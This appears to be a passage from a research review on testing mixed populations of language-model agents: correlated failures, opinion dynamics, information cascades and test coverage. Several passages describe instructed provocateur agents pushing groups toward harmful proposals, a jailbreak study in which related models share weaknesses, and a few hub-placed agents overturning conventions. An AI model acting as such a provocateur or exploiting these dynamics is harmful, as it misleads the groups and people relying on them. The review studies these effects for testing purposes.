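The cause of shared failures matters for fixing them, but for deciding whether to trust a majority vote, it only matters that the failures coincide, as Knight and Leveson observed about their programs. Coinciding failures harm the vote equally whether they come from hard questions or from shared training data.

Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If every firm ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and good recruiters would have rejected them too. Applying to more firms wouldn't have helped the rest, because the models tended to make the same errors.

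Earlier theory, summarised in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), is divided on whether applicants as a whole lose when firms share a scoring rule. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared rule can look best to each firm and still leave everyone worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg later found that monoculture can help applicants find suitable jobs, while making the results more uneven for some of them. The 2026 paper also notes that a task often has many equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, but that ordinary training rarely takes advantage of this.

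### Separate judgements and shared conversations

Errors cancel only if the models' judgements are combined before anyone acts on them. Suppose five purchasing agents each have a 20% chance of approving a fraudulent invoice, independently of each other. If payment requires three approvals, the fraud succeeds 5.8% of the time. If one approval is enough, it succeeds 67% of the time, even though the agents are just as diverse, and adding more agents raises that rate.

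The members also have to make their estimates before they hear from each other. Suppose five estimators have independent errors of variance $\sigma^2$, and the first announces its estimate. If the other four then move halfway towards that number, each of their estimates becomes more accurate, with its error variance falling from $\sigma^2$ to $0.50\sigma^2$. But the group's average becomes less accurate. Its error variance doubles from $0.20\sigma^2$ to $0.40\sigma^2$, because the first member's error is now in every estimate.

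Real conversations can also help, since members may point out mistakes or supply missing facts. But once the members start talking, a developer can no longer use a correlation measured in separate tests to predict how much averaging will help. The correlation is even less useful in the asset market of Saxena and colleagues, where the agents' forecasts set the price they were trying to forecast.

### The case for agents that disagree

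Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (*PNAS Nexus*) that nobody can guarantee the alignment of a sufficiently general AI system. They say developers should therefore cultivate agents with different and only partly compatible goals, so that the agents keep each other in check and prevent the group from converging on something harmful.

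The argument starts from Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, which is known as the halting problem. The researchers describe an agent whose answers settle only if some other program stops, so no procedure can decide for every agent whether its answers will settle. This doesn't make any particular agent unpredictable. For example, an agent that must finish after 50 comments will certainly finish, and the study's own debates had that limit.

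*Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI* claims that the probability of every agent adopting harmful behaviour falls exponentially as the number of agents grows, if the agents are independent and have unrelated objectives. If five such agents each turn harmful 10% of the time, the probability that all five do so at once is 1 in 100,000. But if 5% of situations make every agent harmful, that probability is at least 5%, however many agents there are. The supplement itself suggests that similarities between the commercial models may come from shared biases in their training data. A single harmful agent may also be enough to cause damage, and the chance that at least one of the five turns harmful is 41% if they are independent.

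An earlier version, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), sets out to test the exponential claim on current models, but its experiment doesn't estimate that probability. The experiment consists of ten debates on ethical topics such as euthanasia and the exploitation of nature, with 1,029 comments in total. One group contained commercial models and a human who tried to provoke them. The other contained open models, two of which were instructed to argue for contrarian or extreme positions. The commercial models kept to a few themes and rarely changed their opinions. The open models' comments spread over more than 12 clusters of meaning, and their opinions shifted often, mostly under the influence of the two models with those instructions.

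Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues interpret this variety as resilience. But their comparison can't isolate the effect of diversity, because both groups contained a mix of models, and the groups differed in which models they used and in the number and kind of provocateurs. Their measure of opinion change, which they checked themselves, is also indirect. It combines shifts in a comment's meaning, complexity and emotional tone, so an agent that only becomes angrier can seem to have changed its mind.

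The results could just as well support the opposite conclusion. The two provocateurs leaned towards proposals that harm people, and the other open models often accepted or tolerated their arguments. The researchers acknowledge that this made the discussion riskier on topics such as euthanasia. If two members can sway a group this easily, a well-meaning supervisor might be able to correct it more easily, but an attacker could also capture it more easily. Testing whether diversity protects a group would require putting the same provocateurs into uniform and mixed groups and counting how often each group endorses a harmful proposal.

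## Can the behaviour of a population be calculated from tests of its members?

Tests of isolated agents reveal little about a group whose members react to each other, but researchers can also test how each agent reacts. They show one agent what the others are doing, record how often it takes each action, and repeat this for every situation it might meet. The resulting table of probabilities is the agent's response function. Researchers can then simulate the population by drawing each agent's actions at random from its table, or solve equations for the whole population, without calling the language model again.

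Calculating a population's behaviour from tests of its members has worked well for simple agents that choose between two options and remember little or nothing, as long as the test includes everything the agents react to. There is much less evidence that it works for populations that mix models, and it fails when agents change how they react.

Calculating a population's behaviour from tests of its members is easier for language models than for people. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, point out that researchers usually have to infer people's reactions from records of what they did. Researchers can put the same question to a language model hundreds of times, and if the prompt is the same, the model will answer with the same probabilities in a test as in a population.

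### Following the majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied one of the simplest cases. Each of $N$ agents starts with one of two arbitrary opinions, +1 or −1. One agent at a time sees a list of everyone else's opinions and chooses its own again. If the average opinion is $m$, the probability that the agent chooses +1 is close to

$$P(m)=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(\beta m)+1\big]$$

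where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number $\beta$, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. At $\beta=0$ it chooses at random.

If all the agents chose again at once, the new average opinion would be about $\tanh(\beta m)$, where $m$ is the current average. With $\beta=0.5$, an average of 0.2 shrinks to 0.10, then to 0.05, and continues towards zero. With $\beta=2$, it grows to 0.38, then to 0.64, and settles near 0.96. The outcome changes at $\beta=1$. This is a mean-field calculation, because each agent responds to the average state of those around it.

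A group with an average of 0.96 still has a few dissenters. To reach full agreement in a reasonable time, a group of $N$ agents needs a majority force above about $(\ln N)/2$, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, the majority force also weakened as the group grew. Llama 3 70B could therefore coordinate in groups of up to about 30 agents, GPT-4o up to about 80 and GPT-4 Turbo up to about 1,000. These models are old, and newer ones may have quite different limits. The more lasting finding is that an agent's response to the same majority can depend on how many others it sees.

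### Conventions and memory

Agents can also coordinate without seeing the whole group. In the naming game, two randomly chosen agents each pick a word, and both gain points if the words match. Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues found in 2025 that populations of language models playing this game can settle on a shared word. A population could favour one word even when its individual agents had no preference.

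In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied this game with agents that chose between two words and remembered the last five rounds. Each round has four possible combinations of an agent's own word and its partner's, so there are $4^5=1{,}024$ full memories. The researchers extracted the model's probability of choosing each word for every memory, then used these probabilities to simulate the game. The results closely matched games played by the models themselves.

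For very large populations, they tracked the share of agents $x_h$ that have memory $h$:

$$\frac{dx_h}{dt}=\sum_{i,j}T(i,j\to h)\,x_i\,x_j-x_h$$

Here $T(i,j\to h)$ is the probability that an agent with memory $i$ will have memory $h$ after meeting an agent with memory $j$. The sum counts the agents that arrive at memory $h$, and the last term removes those that leave it. Solving the equations shows which word the population will settle on.

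An agent's first choice is a poor predictor of which option its population will settle on. When choosing between "her" and "his", the four models tested had nearly the same initial tendencies. But populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his". The difference came from how the agents responded to earlier rounds.

Larger populations were more predictable. For one pair of words, the same word won in 63% of runs with a small GPT-4o population, then in 72%, 98% and finally 100% as the population grew. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words. Every population consisted of copies of one model.

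The calculation above assumes that any agent can meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) used the same stored responses to simulate networks of up to 100,000 agents, where each agent meets only its contacts. Of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, 40 favoured the same word on every network. In the other two, changing the network reversed the outcome. For example, GPT-4o agents choosing between "she" and "he" settled on "she" in at least 95% of runs when any agent could meet any other, but on "he" in 71% to 100% of runs, depending on population size, when each agent had four fixed contacts.

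Sparse networks also produced agreement on a word pair on which Llama agents otherwise failed to agree, but only when agents kept the same contacts, which made their memories correlated. A simple mean-field calculation misses such effects because it treats an agent's contacts as independent.

### Calculating how far a post spreads

Baumann and Starnini tested the method on information cascades, in which agents share a post because their contacts have shared it. All the agents ran on Mistral 7B, a small open model. The prompt described a social media user who tries to maximise engagement, gave the text of a short political post, and stated that $m$ of the $k$ peers the user follows supported it. The agent answered yes or no to sharing the post.

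Each simulation used a network of 1,000 agents, a few of which, called seeds, had already shared the post at the start. The remaining agents decided whether to share it each time another of their contacts did, and they could not undo a decision to share. The simulation ended when a round produced no new sharers.

The response function $f(m,k)$ is the probability that an agent shares at one such decision when $m$ of its $k$ contacts have shared. Baumann and Starnini asked the model 200 times for each combination of $m$, $k$ and post, which gives a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. They covered 147 values of $k$ between 1 and 155, which took about two million queries per post.

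An agent that declines gets another chance when the next contact shares. The probability that it has shared by the time $m$ contacts have done so is therefore

$$F(m,k)=1-\prod_{m'=1}^{m}\big(1-f(m',k)\big)$$

For instance, if the agent has a 20% chance of sharing after the first contact and a 50% chance after the second, its chance of sharing at least once is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%.

The next step is to find $q$, the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that ends up sharing:

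$$q=\rho_0+(1-\rho_0)\sum_k w_k\sum_{m=0}^{k-1}\binom{k-1}{m}q^m(1-q)^{k-1-m}F(m,k)$$

Here $\rho_0$ is the share of seeds and $w_k$ is the share of links that lead to an agent with $k$ contacts. That agent is either a seed or has shared because of its other $k-1$ contacts, each of which shares with the same probability $q$. The cascade stops at the smallest solution for $q$, and a similar sum over all $k$ contacts gives its final size.

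Suppose that each agent in a large random network has five contacts and shares a post once two of them have shared it. If 5% of agents are seeds, the smallest solution is $q\approx0.097$, and the post reaches about 12% of the population. If 6% are seeds, the only solution is $q=1$, and the post reaches everyone. The tipping point lies between these two values, although the agents' rule for sharing is the same on both sides of it.

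Baumann and Starnini compared such calculations with simulations in which the language model made every decision. They used four posts and three kinds of network, with 100 runs for each number of seeds. The calculations closely matched the simulated cascades, including most of their tipping points, though two posts spread slightly earlier than predicted. This agreement partly follows from the design, because the agents see only the post and two numbers, and the response function records their reaction to those same inputs. Leaving out one of the numbers was therefore a more informative test.

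### Why 2 of 10 is different from 20 of 100

An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post had a probability of at most 0.01 of sharing it too. When it saw 20 of 100 contacts share one, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. The fraction is the same in both cases, so a response function based only on the fraction must be wrong for at least one of them.

The number of sharers that agents needed among their contacts before they were more likely than not to share wasn't fixed either. It rose from about six or seven with 20 contacts to about 12 to 18 with 152 contacts, while the fraction of contacts needed fell from about 28% to 34% to about 8% to 12%.

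To see how much this matters, Baumann and Starnini repeated the calculation with the measured responses averaged over all values of $k$. The error was largest on a network where a few agents, called hubs, have many contacts. The average gave every value of $k$ equal weight, however many agents had it, so agents with at least 10 contacts supplied 94% of the average but made up 11% of the population. On that network, the correct response function put the tipping point at 4% to 13% seeds, depending on the post, while the averaged one put it at 1% or less.

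Weighting the average by how many agents have each number of contacts only partly reduced the error in the final size, from 14% of the population to 9% on average across all posts and networks. Weighting by how often links lead to each kind of agent reduced it to about 8%.

Calculating from the average response can also underestimate how far a post spreads. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post supporting gun rights, the agent shared it 82% of the time, compared with 45% for the average response. On a sparse network, the post spread from fewer than 2% of agents to about 73%, a cascade that the averaged calculation did not predict.

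Testing an agent in one large group and applying the result elsewhere usually gave worse predictions. When the researchers matched the fraction of sharers, the calculation predicted that every post would spread widely, even from the smallest seed they tried. It predicted hardly any spread when they matched the number instead. The size of the error also varied by post, so they could not correct it using facts about the network alone.

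Developers face the same problem if they test an agent among 100 others and deploy it among 10. The agent may be unchanged, but the test measured its response to a different situation.

### *Physics of Agents* and the pull of other opinions

Most agents exchange arguments as well as counts. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) simulated 9,600 communities in which agents discussed a question for eight rounds. The simulations covered every combination of four models, 60 questions and 10 networks, with four runs of each. Forty of the questions were mathematics problems with two possible answers, and 20 were political statements that an agent could support or oppose.

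Each community usually had 32 agents. For the political statements, every agent received a different personal profile, and for the mathematics problems, each received a worked solution to a different problem. Each agent first answered alone. In each later round, it read short messages from its contacts and then answered again. The messages came in two lists, one from sources it "tends to agree with" and one from sources it "tends to disagree with".

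El and colleagues reduced each agent's opinion to $s_i=+1$ or $s_i=-1$ and predicted the next one with a simple rule:

$$P\big(s_i(t+1)=+1\big)=\sigma\Big(a\sum_{j\in\text{friendly}}s_j(t)+b\sum_{j\in\text{unfriendly}}s_j(t)+g_i\Big)$$

The function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. The weights $a$ and $b$ measure the social pressure from friendly and unfriendly contacts, while $g_i$ is the agent's own bias on the question. Suppose $a=2$, $b=0.5$ and $g_i=-1$, and the agent has one contact of each kind. If both support the statement, the sum is 1.5 and the agent supports it with probability 0.82. If the friendly contact opposes the statement instead, the sum becomes −2.5 and the probability falls to 0.08.

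The rule comes from the Ising model, which physicists use to describe magnets whose atoms tend to align with their neighbours. De Marzo and colleagues' majority rule is the special case in which every agent sees all the others, all opinions have equal weight and no agent has a bias of its own.

El and colleagues estimated these weights by running whole communities rather than questioning agents separately. They recorded every change of opinion and chose the weights that made the observed next opinions most probable. They calculated each agent's bias from numerical summaries of its profile and the question, so that the rule could be applied to new questions, and then tested the rule on questions they had not used for fitting. This approach needs far fewer measurements than a full response function, but it requires running the communities first.

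In every fitted case, friendly contacts had a stronger effect than unfriendly ones. The weight of an unfriendly contact was usually positive, so agents were still drawn towards the opinions of sources they supposedly disagreed with. This may explain why communities usually moved towards consensus instead of splitting into two lasting camps.

### How well did the rule predict?

El and colleagues used balanced accuracy because most agents keep their opinion in most rounds, which would make ordinary accuracy misleading. They divided the cases into four groups, by whether the agent changed its mind and which opinion it ended up with, and averaged the accuracy over the four. A forecaster that always copies the current opinion scores 50% on this measure when predicting one round ahead.

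For the communities built on a single model, the rule scored 75% to 86% when predicting the next round from the current opinions. It scored 61% to 77% on full rollouts, which are harder because the rule starts from the first opinions and has to use its own predictions after that.

The researchers also tested a mixed group of 64 agents, made by running each of 32 profiles once on GPT-5.6 Sol and once on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table compares the rule with simpler alternatives on new questions.

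| Method | Political, one round | Political, full rollout | Mathematics, one round | Mathematics, full rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions never change | 50.0% | 63.3% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Agent's own bias only | 51.7% | 51.7% | 48.4% | 48.4% |
| Own bias and the group's average opinion | 57.3% | 56.3% | 75.0% | 70.9% |
| Own bias and contacts, with equal and opposite weights | 63.3% | 59.0% | 48.4% | 47.9% |
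| Own bias and contacts, with separate weights | 81.9% | 70.4% | 80.0% | 67.4% |

The full rule, in the last row, was the best method for one-round predictions and for political rollouts. On mathematics rollouts, however, the group's average opinion was a better predictor than the network of contacts. This may be because the agents tended to move together towards the correct answer, which would make the details of the network less important.

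The results are encouraging for mixed populations but don't show that a mixture's behaviour can be calculated from tests of its members, because El and colleagues fitted the rule to the mixed group. They used one network for both fitting and testing, ran each question once, and tried only an even split between the models. The rule also has no term for the model an agent runs on, so two agents with the same profile get the same bias. On mathematics, it predicted DeepSeek agents better than GPT agents, with one-round scores of 83.5% and 74.5%. A more direct test would fit the rule to groups made up of a single model, then use it to predict several mixtures.

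Single runs were also hard to predict. In the communities built on one model, four repeats of the same set-up often ended differently. For example, the original majority could survive in one repeat and be overturned in another. El and colleagues therefore also compared the distribution of outcomes. They simulated communities by having the rule choose opinions at random with the calculated probabilities, then sorted these communities into five kinds of outcome. The share of each kind differed from its share in the real communities by an average of about 3 percentage points for mathematics and 5 for politics.

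### Calculating a mixture from separate responses

Baumann and Starnini suggest that a mixed population needs one response function per model. Their equations are easy to extend if the models are scattered at random through the network and agents react only to the number of sharers. If a share $c$ of the agents runs on model A and the rest on model B, the combined response is

$$F(m,k)=c\,F_A(m,k)+(1-c)\,F_B(m,k)$$

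In the earlier example, each agent shared after two of its five contacts had, and a seed of 5% reached about 12% of the population. If one agent in a hundred instead runs on a different model that shares after only one contact has, the same 5% seed reaches every agent. Such a small change has this effect because the population was already close to its tipping point. A calculation like this could show developers which mixtures to avoid, but Baumann and Starnini tested only copies of one model.

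The formula also assumes that an agent reacts the same way to every model. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, tested this with pairs drawn from seven open models. Two models separately gave a yes-or-no judgement on a text, such as whether it was sarcastic. When they disagreed, one received the other's answer and explanation and judged the text again. An influence score of 0 means the other model's answer had no effect, and a score of 1 means the model that received it always changed its own answer.

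Scores depended more on the model receiving the message than on the one sending it. Average scores had a standard deviation of 0.19 across receivers and 0.10 across senders. Using one response function for each receiving model, regardless of the sender, may therefore be a reasonable first approximation, though it would miss some large differences between pairs.

A model's response to copies of itself may not predict its response in a mixed population. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was 17% to 79% less open to influence from other models than from copies of itself, depending on the task, while Llama 70B was 13% to 27% more open to influence from other models. Some of these differences may come from the choice of texts, because two copies can disagree only on texts about which the model already gives varying answers.

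Testing each model's confidence separately doesn't help much either. Gemma 27B nearly always repeated its own answer when tested alone, yet on the sarcasm task it had an average influence score of 0.89 as a receiver. Across models and tasks, the more consistent models tended to be easier to influence.

Leaving a small detail out of the prompt can affect the result even more than changing which models are paired. When Qwen 72B saw its own earlier answer next to Llama 70B's opposing one, the influence score was only 0.13. When Laustsen and colleagues removed the earlier answer, the score rose to 0.76. With the roles reversed, Llama 70B's score was 0.53 both with and without its earlier answer. A test that omitted earlier answers would therefore have given an accurate score for Llama 70B but a far too high one for Qwen 72B.

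### When agents remember more or change strategy

All these calculations concern a choice between two options, and the table of responses grows quickly when agents have more options or longer memories. In the naming game, a third word would increase the number of full memories from 1,024 to 59,049. With two words and a memory of ten rounds, there would be more than a million. An agent that reads free text and uses tools can encounter far more situations than anyone could test.

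Simpler rules avoid this problem by leaving information out. El and colleagues' rule uses only whether a contact is for or against, not the contact's message. But the arguments in a message can affect the result. When Laustsen and colleagues swapped the answers and explanations of gpt-oss-20b and Llama 70B, so that each model saw its own reasoning as the other's, both still tended to favour the reasoning that gpt-oss-20b had written. Two groups with the same opinions and contacts might therefore develop differently because one contains a more persuasive explanation.

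Agents that change strategy cause a deeper problem, because the calculation uses the same response function throughout. In mixed markets, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash stopped forecasting the fundamental value and began to follow the trend.

The model's weights had not changed, only its input, so a fixed response function of the market's whole history could in principle describe this switch. In practice, there are far too many possible histories to test them all, and a test has to include the ones that lead to a switch to reveal it.

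If an agent changes, even a complete set of measurements becomes outdated. An agent can change when its provider updates the model, when it rewrites its own code, or as its stored memories accumulate. A change that looks minor in tests of one agent may still have a large effect on the population. In the example with five contacts, the calculation is the same whether the one agent in a hundred that shares early is a new model or an old one whose behaviour has changed.

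Baumann and Starnini propose adding detail to the response function step by step. A developer would start with a simple version, compare its predictions with the results of a full simulation, and add personas and then memory until the two agree. The remaining gap would indicate how predictable the agents are. This method still requires some full simulations, and deciding how many to run is a separate problem.

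Well-connected agents need more careful measurement than others. In Baumann and Starnini's calculation, errors about these agents have an effect disproportionate to their number, because many links lead to them. Passaro and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they tested how many added agents that always used the losing word were needed to overturn an established convention. On their most uneven network, the median share of the population needed was 35% when these agents had the fewest contacts, 16% when they were placed at random, and 3% when they occupied the hubs.

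## How many systems and combinations have to be tested?

Testing every possible population is impractical even with a modest number of models. Fifteen models can fill the six places in the asset market of Saxena and colleagues in 38,760 ways, and running each 50 times would take about 1.9 million runs. Developers can run far fewer tests, but every method of reducing the number relies on an assumption about where faults occur.

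The count treats two markets as the same if they contain the same models in the same numbers, because the price depends only on the average forecast. A model may fill several places, so the number of compositions is

$$\binom{15+6-1}{6}=\binom{20}{6}=38{,}760$$

Each run needs 300 forecasts, one from each of six agents in each of 50 periods. All 1.9 million runs would need about 580 million forecasts. At a tenth of a cent per forecast, they would cost roughly $580,000.

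The main results of Saxena and colleagues cover 18 compositions: the 15 single-model markets, the mixture of six models, and two markets that combine five copies of Qwen3-14B with one other model. Adding a 16th model would create 15,504 more possible compositions. Updating one of the existing 15 would make any results for the 11,628 compositions that include it out of date.

The number is larger still if it matters which model does which job. The mixed town in *Emergence World* divided ten roles among four models, in groups of two, two, three and three. If each model keeps the same number of agents, the roles can be assigned in 25,200 ways, and the published run used one of them. The Alan Turing Institute's *Multi-Agent System Testing* lists this rapid growth in possible interactions as a limit on the method, and describes comprehensive testing as infeasible beyond small numbers of agents.

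### How many runs does one composition need?

Suppose that a market forms a bubble in a share $p$ of its runs. After $n$ runs, the 95% margin of error on the measured share is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is largest when $p$ is 0.5. Fifty runs therefore fix a rate of 50% only to within about 14 percentage points. A margin of five points takes 385 runs, and a margin of one point takes about 9,600. Comparing two compositions is harder because both measurements are uncertain. If two markets each form bubbles about half the time, 50 runs of each can reliably reveal only differences larger than about 20 points.

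Outcomes that never happen are easier to pin down. An event with probability $p$ stays away for $n$ independent runs with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the runs leave plausible:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

This limit is about 6% for 50 runs without a bubble and 39% for six. Some of the single-model markets had only six runs.

Testers learn more from a few runs if they record how close each run came to failing, not only whether it failed. GPT-4o Mini formed no bubble in six runs, and the price in its markets peaked on average only 58% above the fundamental value. That is far below the bubble threshold, so it gives more reason for confidence than the bubble count alone. Testers can start with a few runs of every chosen composition and use the remaining runs on those with mixed or borderline results.

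In practice, cost often determines the number of runs. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested 13 models, with 20 seeds per difficulty level for open models but only 10 for closed ones because of the price of access. Its margins of error are therefore wider for the closed models, by about 40% if open and closed models' scores vary equally from run to run.

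### How many variants can stand in for the rest?

A company may also release more variants of one system than it can test. Suppose it fine-tunes its purchasing agent separately for each of 5,000 customers, tests 60 of these variants drawn at random, and finds no failures. If a share $p$ of all the variants would fail the test, the chance of finding no failures among 60 is $(1-p)^{60}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.049. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of its variants would fail, which could still be over 200 agents. Lowering the limit to 1% would require testing 299 variants without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% would require about 3,000.

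This calculation assumes that the 60 variants are independent. Now suppose that they belong to six families of ten, each descended from one intermediate model, and that failures within a family have a correlation of 0.5. Correlated variants provide less information, just as correlated estimates add less to an average. Sixty variants in families of ten are worth

$$\frac{60}{1+(10-1)\times 0.5}\approx 11$$

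independent ones. Replacing 60 with 11 in the previous calculation raises the limit from 5% to roughly 24%. This is an approximation, because the formula describes the precision of an average rather than the chance of a clean result. A common statistical model of clustered failures, the beta-binomial distribution, gives about 16%. Either way, the company knows much less than it would from 60 unrelated variants.

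Testing more siblings hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.5, a family is equivalent to at most two independent variants, so six families are equivalent to at most 12, even if the company tests thousands of their members. Testing 60 variants, two from each of 30 families, would be equivalent to testing 40 independent ones and would lower the limit to about 7%. It is therefore better to test a few variants from many families than many variants from a few.

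A clean result contains no failures to compare, so the company has to estimate the correlation from earlier faults or from experiments on similar systems. In the jailbreak study of Chang and colleagues, models from one pretraining run had nearly identical weaknesses, which suggests that the correlation can be high. The limit also applies only to faults that the test can trigger and only to the pool that the company sampled, so the company has to draw a new sample for next year's variants.

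### Covering every pair or triple

Software testers face a similar problem when a program has many settings. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing neural networks, describes combinatorial testing as their usual answer. The tester builds a covering array, a small set of tests in which every combination of values for any $t$ settings occurs at least once. With $t=2$, the array covers all pairs of values. A higher $t$ covers more interactions but needs more tests.

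In the asset market, a tester can make every pair of models meet at least once by dividing the 15 models into five groups of three and running a market for every pair of groups. This takes ten markets. To cover every triple, the tester can divide the models into seven groups of two and an eighth group of one, then run a market for every set of three groups. This takes 56 markets, some with a spare place that any model can fill.

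| What the tests cover | Markets | Runs, at 50 per market |
|---|---|---|
| Every composition | 38,760 | 1,938,000 |
| Every set of six different models | 5,005 | 250,250 |
| Every triple of models | 56 | 2,800 |
| Every pair of models | 10 | 500 |

These designs need far fewer tests, but they can be relied on only for faults that need just two or three particular models. A price bubble may instead depend on how many members of the market follow the trend. Suppose four of the 15 models do so, and a bubble forms only if all four are in the market. If the four are in different groups of the pairs design, no market contains more than two of them and the tester never sees a bubble. If three of them share a group, one market contains all four. The triples design can miss the bubble in the same way. Both designs also leave out markets with several copies of one model, unless the tester treats the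 number of copies as another setting.

*TestifAI* points out that earlier uses of combinatorial testing on neural networks were meant to provide varied inputs and coverage, not to predict how combined disturbances would affect a model. Finding that ten combinations of AI systems produce calm markets therefore doesn't show that an untested eleventh will too.

Coverage figures can also be misleadingly high. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for retesting agents whose behavior varies between runs, defines model coverage as the share of the intended models on which a developer has tested the agent. Testing each of the 15 models only with copies of itself would give 100% model coverage, but would test only 15 of the 38,760 compositions.

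If one developer builds the whole system, the tester can cover its planned connections instead. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) represents a workflow as a graph. The nodes are agents and tools, and the links show which tools each agent may use, which tools are restricted, and which agents may delegate to which others. The tester then measures how many agents and links of each kind the tests have exercised. Task success is a poor substitute for this measure because agents can complete a task without using most of the links.

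Existing tests often miss these parts of a system. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) studied the test suites of agent harnesses, the software that surrounds a language model and acts on its output. Among 98 decision points that control how agents' work is organised, the tests exercised every possible outcome for only 14 and never reached 62. Covering the gaps would improve testing with little effort, but a market of agents from unrelated companies has no comparable set of known decision points to test.

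### Testing with unfamiliar partners

Agents that learn together can develop habits that work only with each other. Cross-play guards against this by pairing a system with partners it was not trained with. Melting Pot, a benchmark for agents trained by reinforcement learning, applied the idea to situations where agents' interests partly conflict. The Concordia contest, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, extended it to language models.

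*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, in which 25 teams each submitted an agent made of code and instructions built around the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages, and played social dilemmas on a reality show. Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers ranked the agents on new ones, with partners the teams had not seen.

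The organisers tested two kinds of mixture. In resident mode, copies of the submitted agent formed the majority and interacted with a few unfamiliar agents, which can show whether a cooperative group withstands uncooperative newcomers. In visitor mode, the submitted agent was in the minority, which can show whether it adapts to the conventions of the group it joins.

Testing only two mixtures takes far less work than testing the full range, but it can miss a threshold between them. On Qi and Guan's ring road, two language-model drivers among 22 cars caused no jams, while six caused a jam in every run. The language-model drivers were a minority in both cases, so a single visitor-mode test could have given either result.

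The average score on the new scenarios was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents clearly outperformed the baseline, a simple rational agent. Several participants told the organisers that their agents had scored much higher during development. Smith and colleagues think the agents may have been overfitted, meaning too closely adapted to the practice scenarios. When a developer tunes an agent against known partners, its scores with them partly reflect how well it suits those particular partners, so a tester needs to keep some partners back until the end.

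The contest had only 14 such held-out scenarios. Every agent ran on the same small model, so the results concern unfamiliar strategies and situations rather than mixtures of different models.

Stronger models still have trouble coordinating with unfamiliar partners. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested leading models in deliberately minimal environments, where the causes of failure are easier to identify than in a complicated game. Independently developed agents had to coordinate at their first meeting. They struggled even in these simple settings, largely because they showed a limited understanding of the coordination problem and reasoned poorly about their partners' beliefs.

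Scores from one pairing also don't reliably predict scores from another. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), results varied substantially with the partner and the layout of the environment, and results for several pairings of language-model agents varied widely from run to run. Fifteen models form 120 pairings, including each model with itself. At 50 runs per pairing, testing them all on one layout takes 6,000 runs and would still miss any behavior that appears only among three or more models.

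### Searching for bad cases

A tester can concentrate on cases similar to those that have already gone badly, instead of spreading tests evenly. Wei, Timmis and Alexander tried this in *Evolving Test Environments to Identify Faults in Swarm Robotics Algorithms* (2017) on a swarm of ten simulated robots, which had to cross a room six metres square without splitting up. Each test case was a map of obstacles, with five numbers per obstacle for its position, length, width and orientation.

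A genetic algorithm, a form of evolutionary search, chose the maps. It first ran the swarm on 20 random maps, then combined and altered the ones on which the swarm did worst to make new maps. These replaced maps on which the swarm did well, and the algorithm repeated the process for many generations.

The algorithm needed a number for how badly the swarm did. Part of it came from the angular order of $N$ robots facing in directions $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$:

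$$\psi=\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}e^{i\theta_n}\right|$$

This is 1 if all the robots face the same way and 0 if their directions cancel out. If five head north and five head east, it is about 0.71. The rest of the score measured whether the robots had separated into clusters. A swarm that never reached the goal got the worst possible score.

Wei and colleagues sorted failures into 20 types by the relative speed and direction of the group that split off. In 8,000 simulated runs, the genetic algorithm found 17 of these types. The same number of runs on random maps produced nine, all of which the genetic algorithm had also found.

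The comparison makes the search look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers had already tuned its settings for this room and swarm size, and the tuning runs aren't included in the 8,000. They also tested only one flocking algorithm, which was already known to have trouble keeping a swarm together. Faults may be much harder to find in a more reliable system.

Wei and colleagues varied the room but not the composition of the swarm. A tester could apply the same procedure to the asset market by evolving lists of six models instead of maps. Twenty lists over 50 generations, with ten runs of each, would take 10,000 runs. However, a composition could look like the worst by luck. If 1,000 different compositions each formed bubbles half the time, about one of them would probably form a bubble in all ten runs. The tester would have to rerun the apparent worst cases before believing the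 result.

Search works best when similar compositions behave similarly, because a moderately bad one then leads towards a worse one. It can easily miss a bad mixture whose neighbours are all harmless. Finding 17 types of failure also doesn't show how often they would occur in ordinary rooms, and finding none would not give an upper limit on the failure rate like the one from 60 random variants.

### Twenty researchers and six agents

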